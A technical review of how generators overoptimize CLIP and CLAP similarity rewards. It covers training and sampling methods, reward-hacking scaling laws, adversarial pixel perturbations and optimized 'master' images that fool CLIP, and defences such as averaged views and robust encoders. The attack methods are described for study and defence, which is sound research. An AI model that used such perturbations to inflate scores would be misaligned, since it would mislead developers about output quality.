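# Overoptimization of CLIP and CLAP Similarity Rewards in Image and Audio Generation

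## How a similarity score is computed and used to steer a generator

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a text matches an image and returns a single number, the similarity score. CLAP (Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining) does the same for a text and a sound. OpenAI researchers published CLIP in 2021 and Microsoft researchers published CLAP in 2022, both mainly to sort images or recordings into whatever categories a user types in.

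Developers of generators, the programs that produce a picture or an audio clip from a written prompt, also use the score as a reward. They train or steer a generator, or filter its outputs, to raise the score. The score is attractive because it takes very little computation. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) scored roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, far faster than any panel of human judges. But the developer wants an output that people would agree matches the prompt, and the score only approximates their judgment. Overoptimization means raising the reward past the point where the match, as people judge it, stops improving or starts to get worse. Many papers call this reward hacking.

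### Contrastive training

CLIP consists of two networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared. In the version Hessel and colleagues used, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 512 numbers. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet.

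Training works through these pairs in batches. From a batch of N pairs the encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the training program computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N values in all. N of these values belong to pairs that really occurred together. The other N² − N are mismatches. For image i the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(Iᵢ, Tⱼ)) ]

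Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and s is a learned scale factor capped at 100. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss of the same form compares each caption with all the images in the batch, and training minimizes the average of the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

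Matching images to captions works like a multiple-choice test, and the researchers chose it because it is easier than predicting a caption's exact words. They had first trained a network to predict those words, but it learned to recognise image categories three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur, ignoring their order. Replacing word prediction in that baseline with the matching task made learning four times as efficient.

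The drawback of this easier task is that any feature that separates the right caption from the others in the batch is good enough. If a batch contains only one picture of a dog on a chair, the words "dog" and "chair" probably suffice to pick out its caption, and the encoders gain little by also recording which is on top. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in CLAP as a "bag-of-words" effect, in which the score depends much more on which sounds are present than on their order or relations.

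The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same constant to every cosine in the batch changes none of the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right caption has a cosine of 0.3 and all 32,767 wrong ones have 0.1. With s at 100, the model gives the right caption a probability above 99.99%, and the loss is practically zero. Training then does almost nothing to push the true pair's cosine from 0.3 towards 1.

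CLAP is trained in the same way as CLIP, but on audio. Its audio encoder takes a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time. Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022), in *CLAP*, trained this encoder alongside a text encoder with the same two-way loss, using 128,010 pairs of sounds and captions, compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs. Later models grew mostly by adding data. Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-Audio-XL*, count 633,526 pairs for LAION-CLAP, an openly available model that much work on audio generation relies on, and 4.6 million for Microsoft's 2023 version. Their own CLAP2, from November 2026, used 365 million pairs and kept the standard CLIP objective. Its largest version averages 53.6% on a benchmark of 30 audio tasks, against 35.2% for LAION-CLAP. Those tasks are classification, clustering and retrieval on existing recordings,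 so the gain alone does not show how reliable the newer scorer would be as a reward.

### The cosine and its scale

For two embeddings a and b, the similarity score is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

that is, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on direction and can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. In practice the range is much narrower. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and the values they saw ran from about 0 to about 0.4. To make the numbers easier to read they defined CLIPScore as

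CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0)

which stretches the observed values over roughly 0 to 1. The formula itself has no ceiling at 1. As *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out, CLIPScore can reach 2.5. Papers that report a "CLIP score" may mean the raw cosine, the cosine times 2.5 or the cosine times 100, and one has to check which before comparing results.

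The same low values appear in audio. Saijo, Ebbers and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Audio-Only Data for Text-Queried Target Sound Extraction*, measured the average cosine between recordings and their human-written captions in AudioCaps, a standard dataset of captioned sounds. It was only around 0.4 for both LAION-CLAP and Microsoft's CLAP, although both models had trained on AudioCaps. One explanation in the paper is that contrastive training with a large scale factor (a low "temperature") tends to leave audio and text embeddings in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. The other is that a recording contains much that its caption leaves out.

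A real recording with an accurate caption scores about 0.4, which leaves an optimizer a lot of room to raise the score above that of real data. Current generators already score at about that level. Ten text-to-audio systems in the comparison by Li and colleagues averaged between 0.415 and 0.476 on Microsoft's CLAP, though with different prompts, so the second decimal is not very informative. Matched pairs of real sounds and captions give little guidance on what a score of 0.6 or 0.7 means.

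Within the ordinary range, the score is informative, which is why people trust it. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with expert ratings of image captions and found a rank correlation of 0.512 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement). This was higher than the correlation for any older metric they tested, even though those metrics used human reference captions. For LAION-CLAP, Li and colleagues cite a linear correlation of 0.472 with human ratings of audio.

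Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on pairs of human captions. When only one caption was right for the image, CLIPScore preferred it 99.3% of the time. When both were right, it agreed with the majority of human raters only 56.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The raters in that dataset saw a reference caption instead of the image, which favours metrics based on references. Several of those reached about 65%.) These results are roughly what one would expect from CLIP's training. The score is very good at telling a match from a mismatch but poor at ranking good matches, which is what an optimizer uses it for once the generator is mostly right.

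### Diffusion and flow generators

Most generators in this field are diffusion or flow models. Both turn random noise into an image or a sound over tens of steps. To train one, developers add noise to real examples, and a network learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of a diffusion model as drawing the next, slightly cleaner sample from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts. In a flow model, the network predicts a velocity instead, and a solver follows it from noise to data, so the starting noise determines the result. Many of these systems work on a compressed version of the image or sound, called the latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels or a waveform at the end. The generator before any reward optimization is called the reference model. Because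 it has learned from real data, it is likely to produce realistic outputs and extremely unlikely to produce most other arrangements of pixels.

### Ways of applying the score

The table lists six common ways to make a generator's outputs score higher, ordered roughly from weak to strong pressure. How far a method can raise the score depends mostly on whether a generator trained on real data still shapes the output, and whether the method uses the scorer's gradient. The gradient gives the small changes to each pixel or audio sample that would raise the score fastest.

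| Method | What it may change | Uses the scorer's gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Only the choice among N finished outputs | No |
| Preference pairs ranked by the score | The generator's weights | No |
| Policy gradients, including GRPO | The generator's weights | No |
| Backpropagation of the score | The generator's weights | Yes |
| Guidance during sampling | The steps of one sampling run | Yes |
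| Direct search | Pixels, latents or synthesizer settings | Usually; evolutionary search does without |

The order is only approximate. A long reinforcement learning run can move a generator much further than a light touch of guidance.

In **best-of-N** sampling, the user generates N outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The reference model is unchanged, and the score plays no part in generating the candidates. We can calculate how far this procedure departs from ordinary sampling, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over best-of-N outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under best-of-N to its probability under ordinary sampling.

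Rank all the outputs that the model might give for a prompt by their score, and let u be an output's place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere. For the best of N, its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(N · uᴺ⁻¹), and since ln u averages −1/N for the highest of N draws, this comes to

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

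For N = 15 that is 2.71 − 0.93, or about 1.77 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression, which many papers quote as an exact value, is an upper bound. It is close to the actual divergence only when the model rarely produces the same output twice. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the same bound with similar ones for other measures of divergence. Beirami and colleagues note that later work extended the result to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models. Images and sounds rarely repeat exactly, so the bound should be close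 to the actual divergence for them.

The derivation also shows why best-of-N changes the reference model's output distribution only modestly. The density N · uᴺ⁻¹ never exceeds N, so selecting from 15 candidates makes no output more than 15 times as likely as before. An image that the reference model would produce once in a billion attempts remains very unlikely. Moving further from the reference model quickly requires many more candidates, because the distance grows only with the logarithm of N.

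| N | Bound on KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

**Preference pairs.** The developer generates several outputs per prompt and trains on a pair, with the highest-scoring output as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. *TangoFlux* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) did this with CLAP. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For diffusion and flow models, DPO compares how accurately the generator reconstructs the winner and the loser from noisy versions, relative to a frozen copy of the reference model, and adjusts the weights so that reconstruction of the winner improves relative to that of the loser. It uses only the order of the two scores, so a winner that leads by 0.001 counts for as much as one that leads by 0.2. Because training changes the weights, it affects every prompt.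 The developer can also repeat the cycle with fresh outputs from the updated model, and the ceiling of N that holds for a single round of selection then no longer applies. A related method, reward-weighted regression, drops the losers and retrains the generator on its own outputs, with more weight on those that scored higher.

**Policy gradients.** Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward as well as its order. Black and colleagues treat the denoising steps as a series of decisions with a single reward at the end. Because each step of a diffusion model draws from a simple bell curve, the program can compute exactly how probable that step was and how this probability changes with the network's weights. The update then follows

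gradient = average over samples of [ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, prompt) × reward ]

The method makes every step that led to a high-reward image more likely. It uses only the reward's value, not its derivative, so the scorer can be a black box. For example, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues used was the image's file size after JPEG compression.

A black-box method is limited to strengthening what the generator already does occasionally. Black and colleagues trained a model on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", where the reward was an automatic comparison between the prompt and another model's description of the image. The original model never succeeded on this prompt, and they judged that training on it alone would probably not have helped, since no sample would have earned a reward to learn from. The model improved on it because learning carried over from easier prompts.

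GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a variant that replaces the raw reward with a comparison inside a group. Li and colleagues generated 24 clips per prompt and gave each an advantage

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes clips that score above the group's average more likely and clips that score below it less likely. A flow model always produces the same clip from the same starting noise, so their method also adds randomness at each step. They report that with too much added randomness, results got worse and reward hacking occurred easily. Their objective includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model.

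Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores. If all 24 clips score between 0.46 and 0.48, those differences count as much as a spread from 0.2 to 0.6 would. Training therefore pushes the generator just as hard when only trivial differences remain, and CLIPScore agreed least with human judgments on differences between good matches.

Policy gradients also work when the generator writes text. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trains a captioning model with CLIPScore as the reward, measured relative to the score of the model's default caption. Words are discrete and cannot change by small amounts, so a method that needs no gradient from the scorer suits the task well.

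Because CLIP, CLAP, the decoder and the generator are all neural networks, a training program can use the chain rule to backpropagate the similarity score into the generator's weights. It computes how each pixel should change to raise the score, then carries that back through the decoder and the denoising steps to get a change for every weight. Backpropagation gets a value for every pixel, rather than the one number per image that policy gradients learn from, so it raises the score with far fewer samples. It also doesn't depend on a sample happening to contain something the scorer rates highly. If a faint pattern would raise the score, the gradient points to it, even when the reference model would never have drawn it. The main practical obstacle is memory, since the program has to keep the intermediate results of every step it backpropagates through, so developers often limit it to the last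 few steps.

**Guidance during sampling.** The gradient can also steer a single output as it forms, while the generator's weights stay fixed. At each step, the program estimates the finished image or clip and scores the estimate. It then computes how the current noisy sample should change to raise the score, multiplies that change by a guidance scale set by the user, and adds the result to the step. At a low scale, the generator's own steps dominate and largely repair whatever looks or sounds unnatural, but at a high scale the scorer's gradient outweighs them. Since the model doesn't change, a bad setting spoils only the output it is used on.

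**Direct search.** The last approach adjusts the output itself. At the extreme, gradient ascent changes the pixels directly. A 224 by 224 image in three colours has 150,528 values, and each can move in whatever direction raises the score. Without a generator, nothing favours recognizable images. Searching over a generator's latents is more constrained because the decoder can only produce the kinds of images or sounds it has learned, although latents far from the usual ones can still give odd results. In audio, some people search over a synthesizer's settings, such as pitch, filters and the rise and fall of loudness. The synthesizer has few settings and a limited range of sounds, but no part of the system has learned what real recordings are like. If the synthesizer provides no gradients, an evolutionary search can try random variations and keep the ones that score best.

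### The rise and fall of the real objective

The best measurements of what happens as optimization pressure increases come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Measuring the effect takes a very large number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained to reproduce its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, while tracking the gold score.

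The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score R followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d (α − β d)   (best-of-N)

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)   (reinforcement learning)

R is zero at the start by definition, and α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that d, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the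 start, where its slope becomes infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random error. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for errors that happen to be positive, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score. Under ordinary assumptions about the error, it still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps favouring length long after extra length has stopped helping.

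They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker, and that more training data helped. The size of the model being optimized made surprisingly little difference, with generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same progress, so a safe distance found with one method can't be applied to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence.

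Training on preference pairs produces a curve of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to models trained with DPO and similar methods, using the rate at which GPT-4 preferred their answers instead of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

How far a generator can usefully be optimized depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, allowing more divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only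 about 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

These constants do not carry over to CLIP or CLAP, and there is reason to think that a similarity score starts from a worse position than the proxies of Gao and colleagues. Those proxies were trained on answers from the same kind of model that they later scored, with labels for which answer was better. CLIP was trained on images and text from the web, and the original CLAP on captioned recordings. Neither training set included comparisons between two outputs of a generator, so there is no obvious counterpart to M, and an optimized generator's outputs may fall outside the range of the training data almost from the first step. There is also no gold model to measure true quality. The training log shows the CLIP reward rising, but tracking quality requires people to look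 at the images or a second scorer that was not used in the optimization.

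## Noise and textures that raise the CLIP score of an image

The quickest way to raise a CLIP score is to change the pixels of an image directly, and the result usually looks like coloured static. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a noisy grey image and gradually adjusted its pixels to raise its score for a caption. With ordinary CLIP encoders, they got mostly noise. Using a generator trained on real images makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

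### How small changes to many pixels add up

Write an image as n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). Let gᵢ be the gradient at xᵢ, meaning how fast the similarity score s changes as xᵢ changes. For small changes δᵢ,

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. Each term is then largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes the term ε|gᵢ|. The largest possible gain is therefore about

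gain ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

For a 224 by 224 image, n is 150,528. Suppose ε is 2/255, a change of two out of 256 brightness levels, which people can't see. If we also assume, for illustration, that the gradients average 0.0001 in size, their sum is about 15 and the gain is 15 × 2/255, or about +0.12. This is a very large gain, since nearly all real images score between 0 and 0.4.

If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel. With gradients all of the same size, the typical total would be ε × 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.0003, nearly 400 times smaller than if every sign matched its gradient. Faint grain therefore changes the score a great deal when its signs match the gradients, but hardly at all when they are random.

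The assumed gradient is about right. Ganz and Elad (2024) measured the effect at the same ε in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, using a benchmark for editing photos by text instruction. The average CLIP score against the text describing the desired result was 0.303 for edits by a strong editing system, 0.274 for the unedited photos, and 0.203 for images of pure noise. After optimized changes of at most 2/255, the unedited photos scored 0.355 and the noise 0.304, about the same as the proper edits. Changes optimized to lower the score brought the proper edits down to 0.205. If the linear estimate held exactly, the gains for the photos and the noise would correspond to average gradients of roughly 0.00007 and 0.00009.

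The formula doesn't make neighbouring pixels change together. People recognize objects by edges and shapes that span many pixels, but the most effective change moves each pixel according to the sign of its own gradient. With an ordinary CLIP model, those signs don't form a picture. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, plotted the gradients for photos and cartoons with target words such as "cat" and "llama". They found no trace of the animals, only a blocky texture caused by the encoder cutting the image into square patches.

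CLIP's training did not discourage such patterns, because its loss compares real images with real captions, and real images almost never contain a faint optimized pattern. Hessel and colleagues found good agreement with human ratings on the same kind of ordinary image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, distinguish agreement between model and people in most cases, which a fixed test can check, from agreement in all cases, which matters once someone searches for exceptions. They have a malicious attacker in mind, but an optimizer makes the same search.

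### Unreadable images that outscore real ones

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) ran the one-step version of this search on a photograph, using a standard attack called the fast gradient sign method. As in the derivation above, the method changes every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The result looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score.

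Their second case used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older kind of image generator that turns a latent into a picture in a single pass. They started from a latent that produced a picture of a dog and adjusted it to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. BigGAN can draw cats, since they are among the 1,000 ImageNet categories it learned from, but the search found a high score close to its starting point without reaching a latent that produces a cat.

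A single image can also score well on many captions. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimized one image to match the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, among them the Mona Lisa and Guernica. Starting from random pixels, they ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent, each on whichever of the ten scores was lowest. The paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33 on their own titles. The optimized image, which shows nothing people can recognize, scored 0.54 or 0.55 on all ten.

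They made two more such images under tighter constraints:

| Method | Constraint | Score on the ten titles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from random pixels | None | 0.54–0.55 |
| Gradient ascent from an existing picture | No value may change by more than 15/255 | 0.45–0.49 |
| Evolutionary search, without gradients | Only images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce | 0.32–0.38 |

The evolutionary search shows that using a black-box method or a pretrained decoder does not necessarily prevent the problem. The search ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, more than half a million images in all, and reached much lower scores than gradient ascent. Its image still scored at least as high on each painting's title as the painting itself did.

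Optimizing an image for some captions also raises its CLIP score for others. One image optimized by gradient ascent for 25 random ImageNet categories outscored 99.9% of the real photographs in those categories and 87% of the photographs in the other 975. Freiberger and colleagues traced this to related meanings. They found that an image optimized for half of the terms under "dog" or "musical instrument" scored nearly as well on the other half.

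Their explanation starts from the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings. The embeddings of real photographs lie in the image region, so even a perfect match scores only about 0.3. An image unlike any photograph can have an embedding much closer to the text embeddings, and so score higher. To test this, they shifted the image and text embeddings partway towards each other. The old unreadable image, which had outscored 99.9% of the photographs, now outscored only 3%. But a new image optimized against the shifted model still outscored 63%, so the gap seems to be only part of the cause.

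BLIP and SigLIP, two later image-text models with better training methods, also gave such images higher scores than real photographs. A CLIP with a convolutional encoder did somewhat better, scoring them about the same as real photographs. Freiberger and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize optimized images that start from existing pictures. It was right 99% of the time, but the test images came from the same attack as the training images. Adding this classifier to the reward would also give the optimizer a second network to exploit.

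### CLIP guidance compared with human judgment

The best evidence from a proper text-to-image generator comes from *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI researchers trained a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters and compared two ways of steering it towards the caption. The first, CLIP guidance, adds the gradient of the CLIP similarity to each denoising step. Because the half-finished images are noisy, the researchers trained a special CLIP on noisy images.

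The alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no scorer. At each step the diffusion model predicts the noise ϵ twice, once with the caption c and once with an empty caption ∅, and then exaggerates the difference:

ϵ̂ = ϵ(∅) + s × (ϵ(c) − ϵ(∅))

With s = 1 this is the ordinary prediction, and larger values of s make the caption count for more.

At the same Fréchet distance, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, CLIP guidance reached much higher CLIP scores than classifier-free guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was producing patterns that misleadingly raised the evaluating CLIP model's score, so they asked people to compare the images. Each rater saw two images and picked the one that looked more like a photograph, or the one that better matched the caption. The researchers first used such ratings to find the best guidance strength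 for each method, then collected 1,000 comparisons per question and converted them into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Method | Match with the caption (Elo points above no guidance) | Photorealism (Elo points above no guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP guidance | 135.5 | 15.4 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 217.1 | 171.3 |

On this scale, the 82-point difference in caption match between the two methods means that people would choose the classifier-free image about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. For photorealism, the figure is 71%. The CLIP score had ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

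CLIP guidance still improved the images, but by much less than the CLIP score suggested. Its images would win about 69% of comparisons on caption match against images made without guidance, and they were no less realistic. Human raters had chosen the guidance strength, so these results show CLIP guidance near its best.

Nichol and colleagues steered image generation with their own CLIP model, trained on noisy images, and scored the results with a different CLIP model that OpenAI had released earlier. If their suspicion is right, patterns that raise the score from one CLIP model can also raise the score from another. The two models shared much of their training data, which may have made this easier.

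Using CLIP to select images worked better than following its gradient. The same study compared GLIDE with DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI generator, with and without keeping only the DALL-E images that CLIP ranked highest. Without this selection, raters preferred GLIDE on caption match 83% of the time. With it, GLIDE's share fell to 71%, so the selected DALL-E images matched their captions better. Photorealism hardly changed. Best-of-N selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, so it is unlikely to select static.

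Searching a generator's latents by gradient carries more risk of overoptimization. BigSleep, a popular program from early 2021, searched for BigGAN latents that produced images with a high CLIP score. Liu and colleagues tested its images with 30,000 captions, measuring how often a model picked the right caption for an image from 100 candidates. CLIP picked correctly for 92% of BigSleep's images and 83% of real photographs. An older retrieval model that was not used in the optimization picked correctly for 29% of BigSleep's images and 69% of real photographs.

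The same table also shows the reverse case. Several earlier GANs had trained against the older retrieval model, and one of them, DM-GAN, scored 92% on that model, well above real photographs, but only 65% on CLIP. In both cases, scoring above real photographs was a sign that the generator had trained on the scoring model, and comparing scores from a second model revealed this.

BigGAN and GLIDE are outdated generators, but the pixel experiments still apply to any current system that uses the same CLIP models as a reward, because they test the scorer. Croce and colleagues' noise images date from 2025 and used encoders trained on LAION-2B, a newer and larger dataset than the one OpenAI used. The GLIDE comparison applies less directly to current systems, since a stronger generator may repair more of the damage at a given guidance strength.

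### Averaging over many views

The oldest fix for this noise came from hobbyists, who in 2021 were sharing notebooks that made pictures by raising a CLIP score. At each step, most of these notebooks cut a few dozen random squares of different sizes out of the image, scaled each to the size CLIP accepts, and used their average score in place of a score for the whole image. Some also tilted the crops or shifted their colours. *The cutouts* (Sloan, 2021) found that people usually explained the crops as a way to let CLIP cover both the whole picture and its details, since it takes only small images, and not as a way to prevent noise.

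Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a defence, which they called AugCLIP:

AugCLIP(text, image) = average of CLIP(text, image′) over random alterations image′ of the image

The alterations were random changes of colour, position and size, and blanked-out patches. The optimizer has to find a pattern that raises the score for most of the altered versions at once. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions usually stops raising the score once the image is moved or resized. A recognizable cat stays recognizable after all of these changes, and it still gets a high score because CLIP was trained on pictures of objects in many sizes, positions and colours.

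In the linear estimate, averaging the gradient over K views shrinks its meaningless part by a factor of √K, provided that part varies independently at each pixel from one view to the next. With 32 views, the +0.12 in the illustration would fall to roughly +0.02. The part of the gradient that points towards a visible cat is similar in most views, so averaging preserves it. Real views of one image overlap and are not independent, so the actual reduction is smaller.

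When Liu and colleagues repeated the dog experiment with AugCLIP, the dog soon turned into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose about as much as before, although they had not optimized it directly. In the first experiment, raising the plain score had not raised AugCLIP in the same way. Developers can use this difference as a quick check. If the score of the unaltered image rises while the average over altered copies stays flat, the optimizer has probably found a fragile pattern.

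On the caption test, FuseDream's images reached 96% to 98% with CLIP and 64% to 66% with the independent retrieval model, almost as high as real photographs. BigSleep's images had reached 29%. AugCLIP doesn't account for all of the improvement, because FuseDream also changed the search by scoring 10,000 random starting points and combining the best few.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With 32 views, each step needs 32 forward and backward passes through the image encoder instead of one, and memory use grows accordingly. Most of the notebooks Sloan looked at used 32 to 40 crops, a number set mainly by graphics card memory. In Sloan's own trial, cutting the number of crops from 30 to 2 made the pictures blurrier and more generic. FuseDream took about three minutes per image on a consumer card, more than half of which went to choosing the starting point.

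Optimizing over crops may also distort the composition. Each crop scores higher if it matches the prompt by itself, so the optimizer probably spreads the subject over the whole picture. Ganz and Elad report that optimizing over many views produced images that matched the text closely but looked unrealistic.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan get a similar effect by representing the image as a sum of layers at several resolutions and optimizing all the layers together. One value in a coarse layer sets the brightness of a whole block of pixels, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients in that block. Gradients with opposite signs cancel, so broad shapes grow faster than static. With this change alone, ordinary CLIP models produced readable pictures. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) also makes pictures in a wide range of subjects and styles using networks that were not trained for generation. An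 ordinary CLIP therefore contains usable information about how things look, but plain gradient ascent on pixels produces static first.

### Encoders trained to resist small changes

Another option is to change the scorer itself. Adversarial training works in two alternating steps. First the program looks for the small change δ to a training image that does the most damage to its score, then it adjusts the encoder so that the altered image scores well again. In CLIPAG, Ganz and Elad write this as

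minimize over the encoder's weights: the sum over image-text pairs of max over δ of [1 − cos(image + δ, text)]

where the cosine compares the two embeddings. They kept δ very small, about 1/255 per pixel value on average, because larger changes might have damaged what CLIP had already learned. They left the text encoder alone and needed only a short training run on eight graphics cards. The gradients of the resulting encoder look recognizably like the thing in the caption, so following them changes the picture in ways that people can see.

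They measured the benefit with CLIPDraw, a program that draws by adjusting a set of curves until the CLIP score is high. They made drawings for 100 prompts and used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to its prompt. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Scorer that guided the drawing | Views per step | Correct according to ConvNeXt CLIP | Correct according to ViT-H/14 CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
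| Ordinary CLIP | One | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | One | 19% | 32% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Many | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Many | 52% | 72% |

With one view and an ordinary CLIP, the drawings contained practically no information about the prompt that another CLIP could detect. Using many views helped more than adversarial training, and combining the two worked best, although in one of the two evaluations the combination barely beat many views alone. For an existing CLIP-based optimization, it therefore makes sense to try averaging over views first, since it needs no new model.

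All the scorers here were CLIP models, so these percentages don't show how people would judge the images. In the first row, two other CLIPs did not share the first one's mistakes, whereas in GLIDE a second CLIP seems to have done so. Perhaps a pattern is more likely to raise a second CLIP's score when a diffusion model has blended it into a plausible image, or when the two CLIPs share training data. Either way, a low score from a second CLIP is good reason to distrust an image, but a high score is weaker evidence in its favor.

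Croce and colleagues used two training methods. One of them, FARE, needs no captions. It trains the encoder to give a slightly altered image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives to the clean one:

minimize: max over δ of ‖ original(image) − new(image + δ) ‖²

Here no pixel value may change by more than 4/255. The robust image encoder still works with CLIP's text encoder because its embeddings stay close to the original ones. When Croce and colleagues repeated their pixel optimization with the robust encoder, clearly recognizable features of the caption appeared, including famous people and paintings that CLIP had memorized. When they optimized many altered views together, ordinary CLIP could also produce meaningful images, but those from the robust encoders were clearly better, which agrees with the CLIPDraw results.

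These encoders classified ordinary images less accurately, as robust models usually do, but they were better at predicting which of two images people find more similar to a third. One ordinary CLIP model matched people's choices 87.2% of the time, and its FARE version 90.6%. Under attack, the ordinary model fell to 0% and the FARE version to 74.3%. This test compares only images, so it is weak evidence of how well the encoder would judge whether an image matches a prompt. Croce and colleagues leave its use for guiding generators to future work.

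### Training the scorer on its own failures

Adversarial training makes the encoder more robust near real images, but an optimizer that starts from noise or makes large changes can end up far from them. The energy-based CLIP of Ganz and Elad therefore adds a second kind of training example. For each caption, the training program starts from random pixels and follows the encoder's gradient for a number of steps to produce an image that the current encoder scores highly. It then trains the encoder to score this image low and the real image high. As the encoder improves, the program has to find new faults, and the images that exploit them become the next training examples. The name comes from energy-based models, which assign low energy to plausible data, and here the energy is the negative of the cosine similarity.

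In the attack test with changes of 2/255, the energy-based model's scores moved by less than 0.01, while ordinary CLIP's had moved by 0.08 to 0.10. Proper edits still scored highest, followed by unedited photos and then noise. But the energy-based scores are on a lower scale, and the lead of proper edits over unedited photos shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. The result is encouraging but far from a guarantee, because reward optimization usually isn't limited to changes as small as 2/255.

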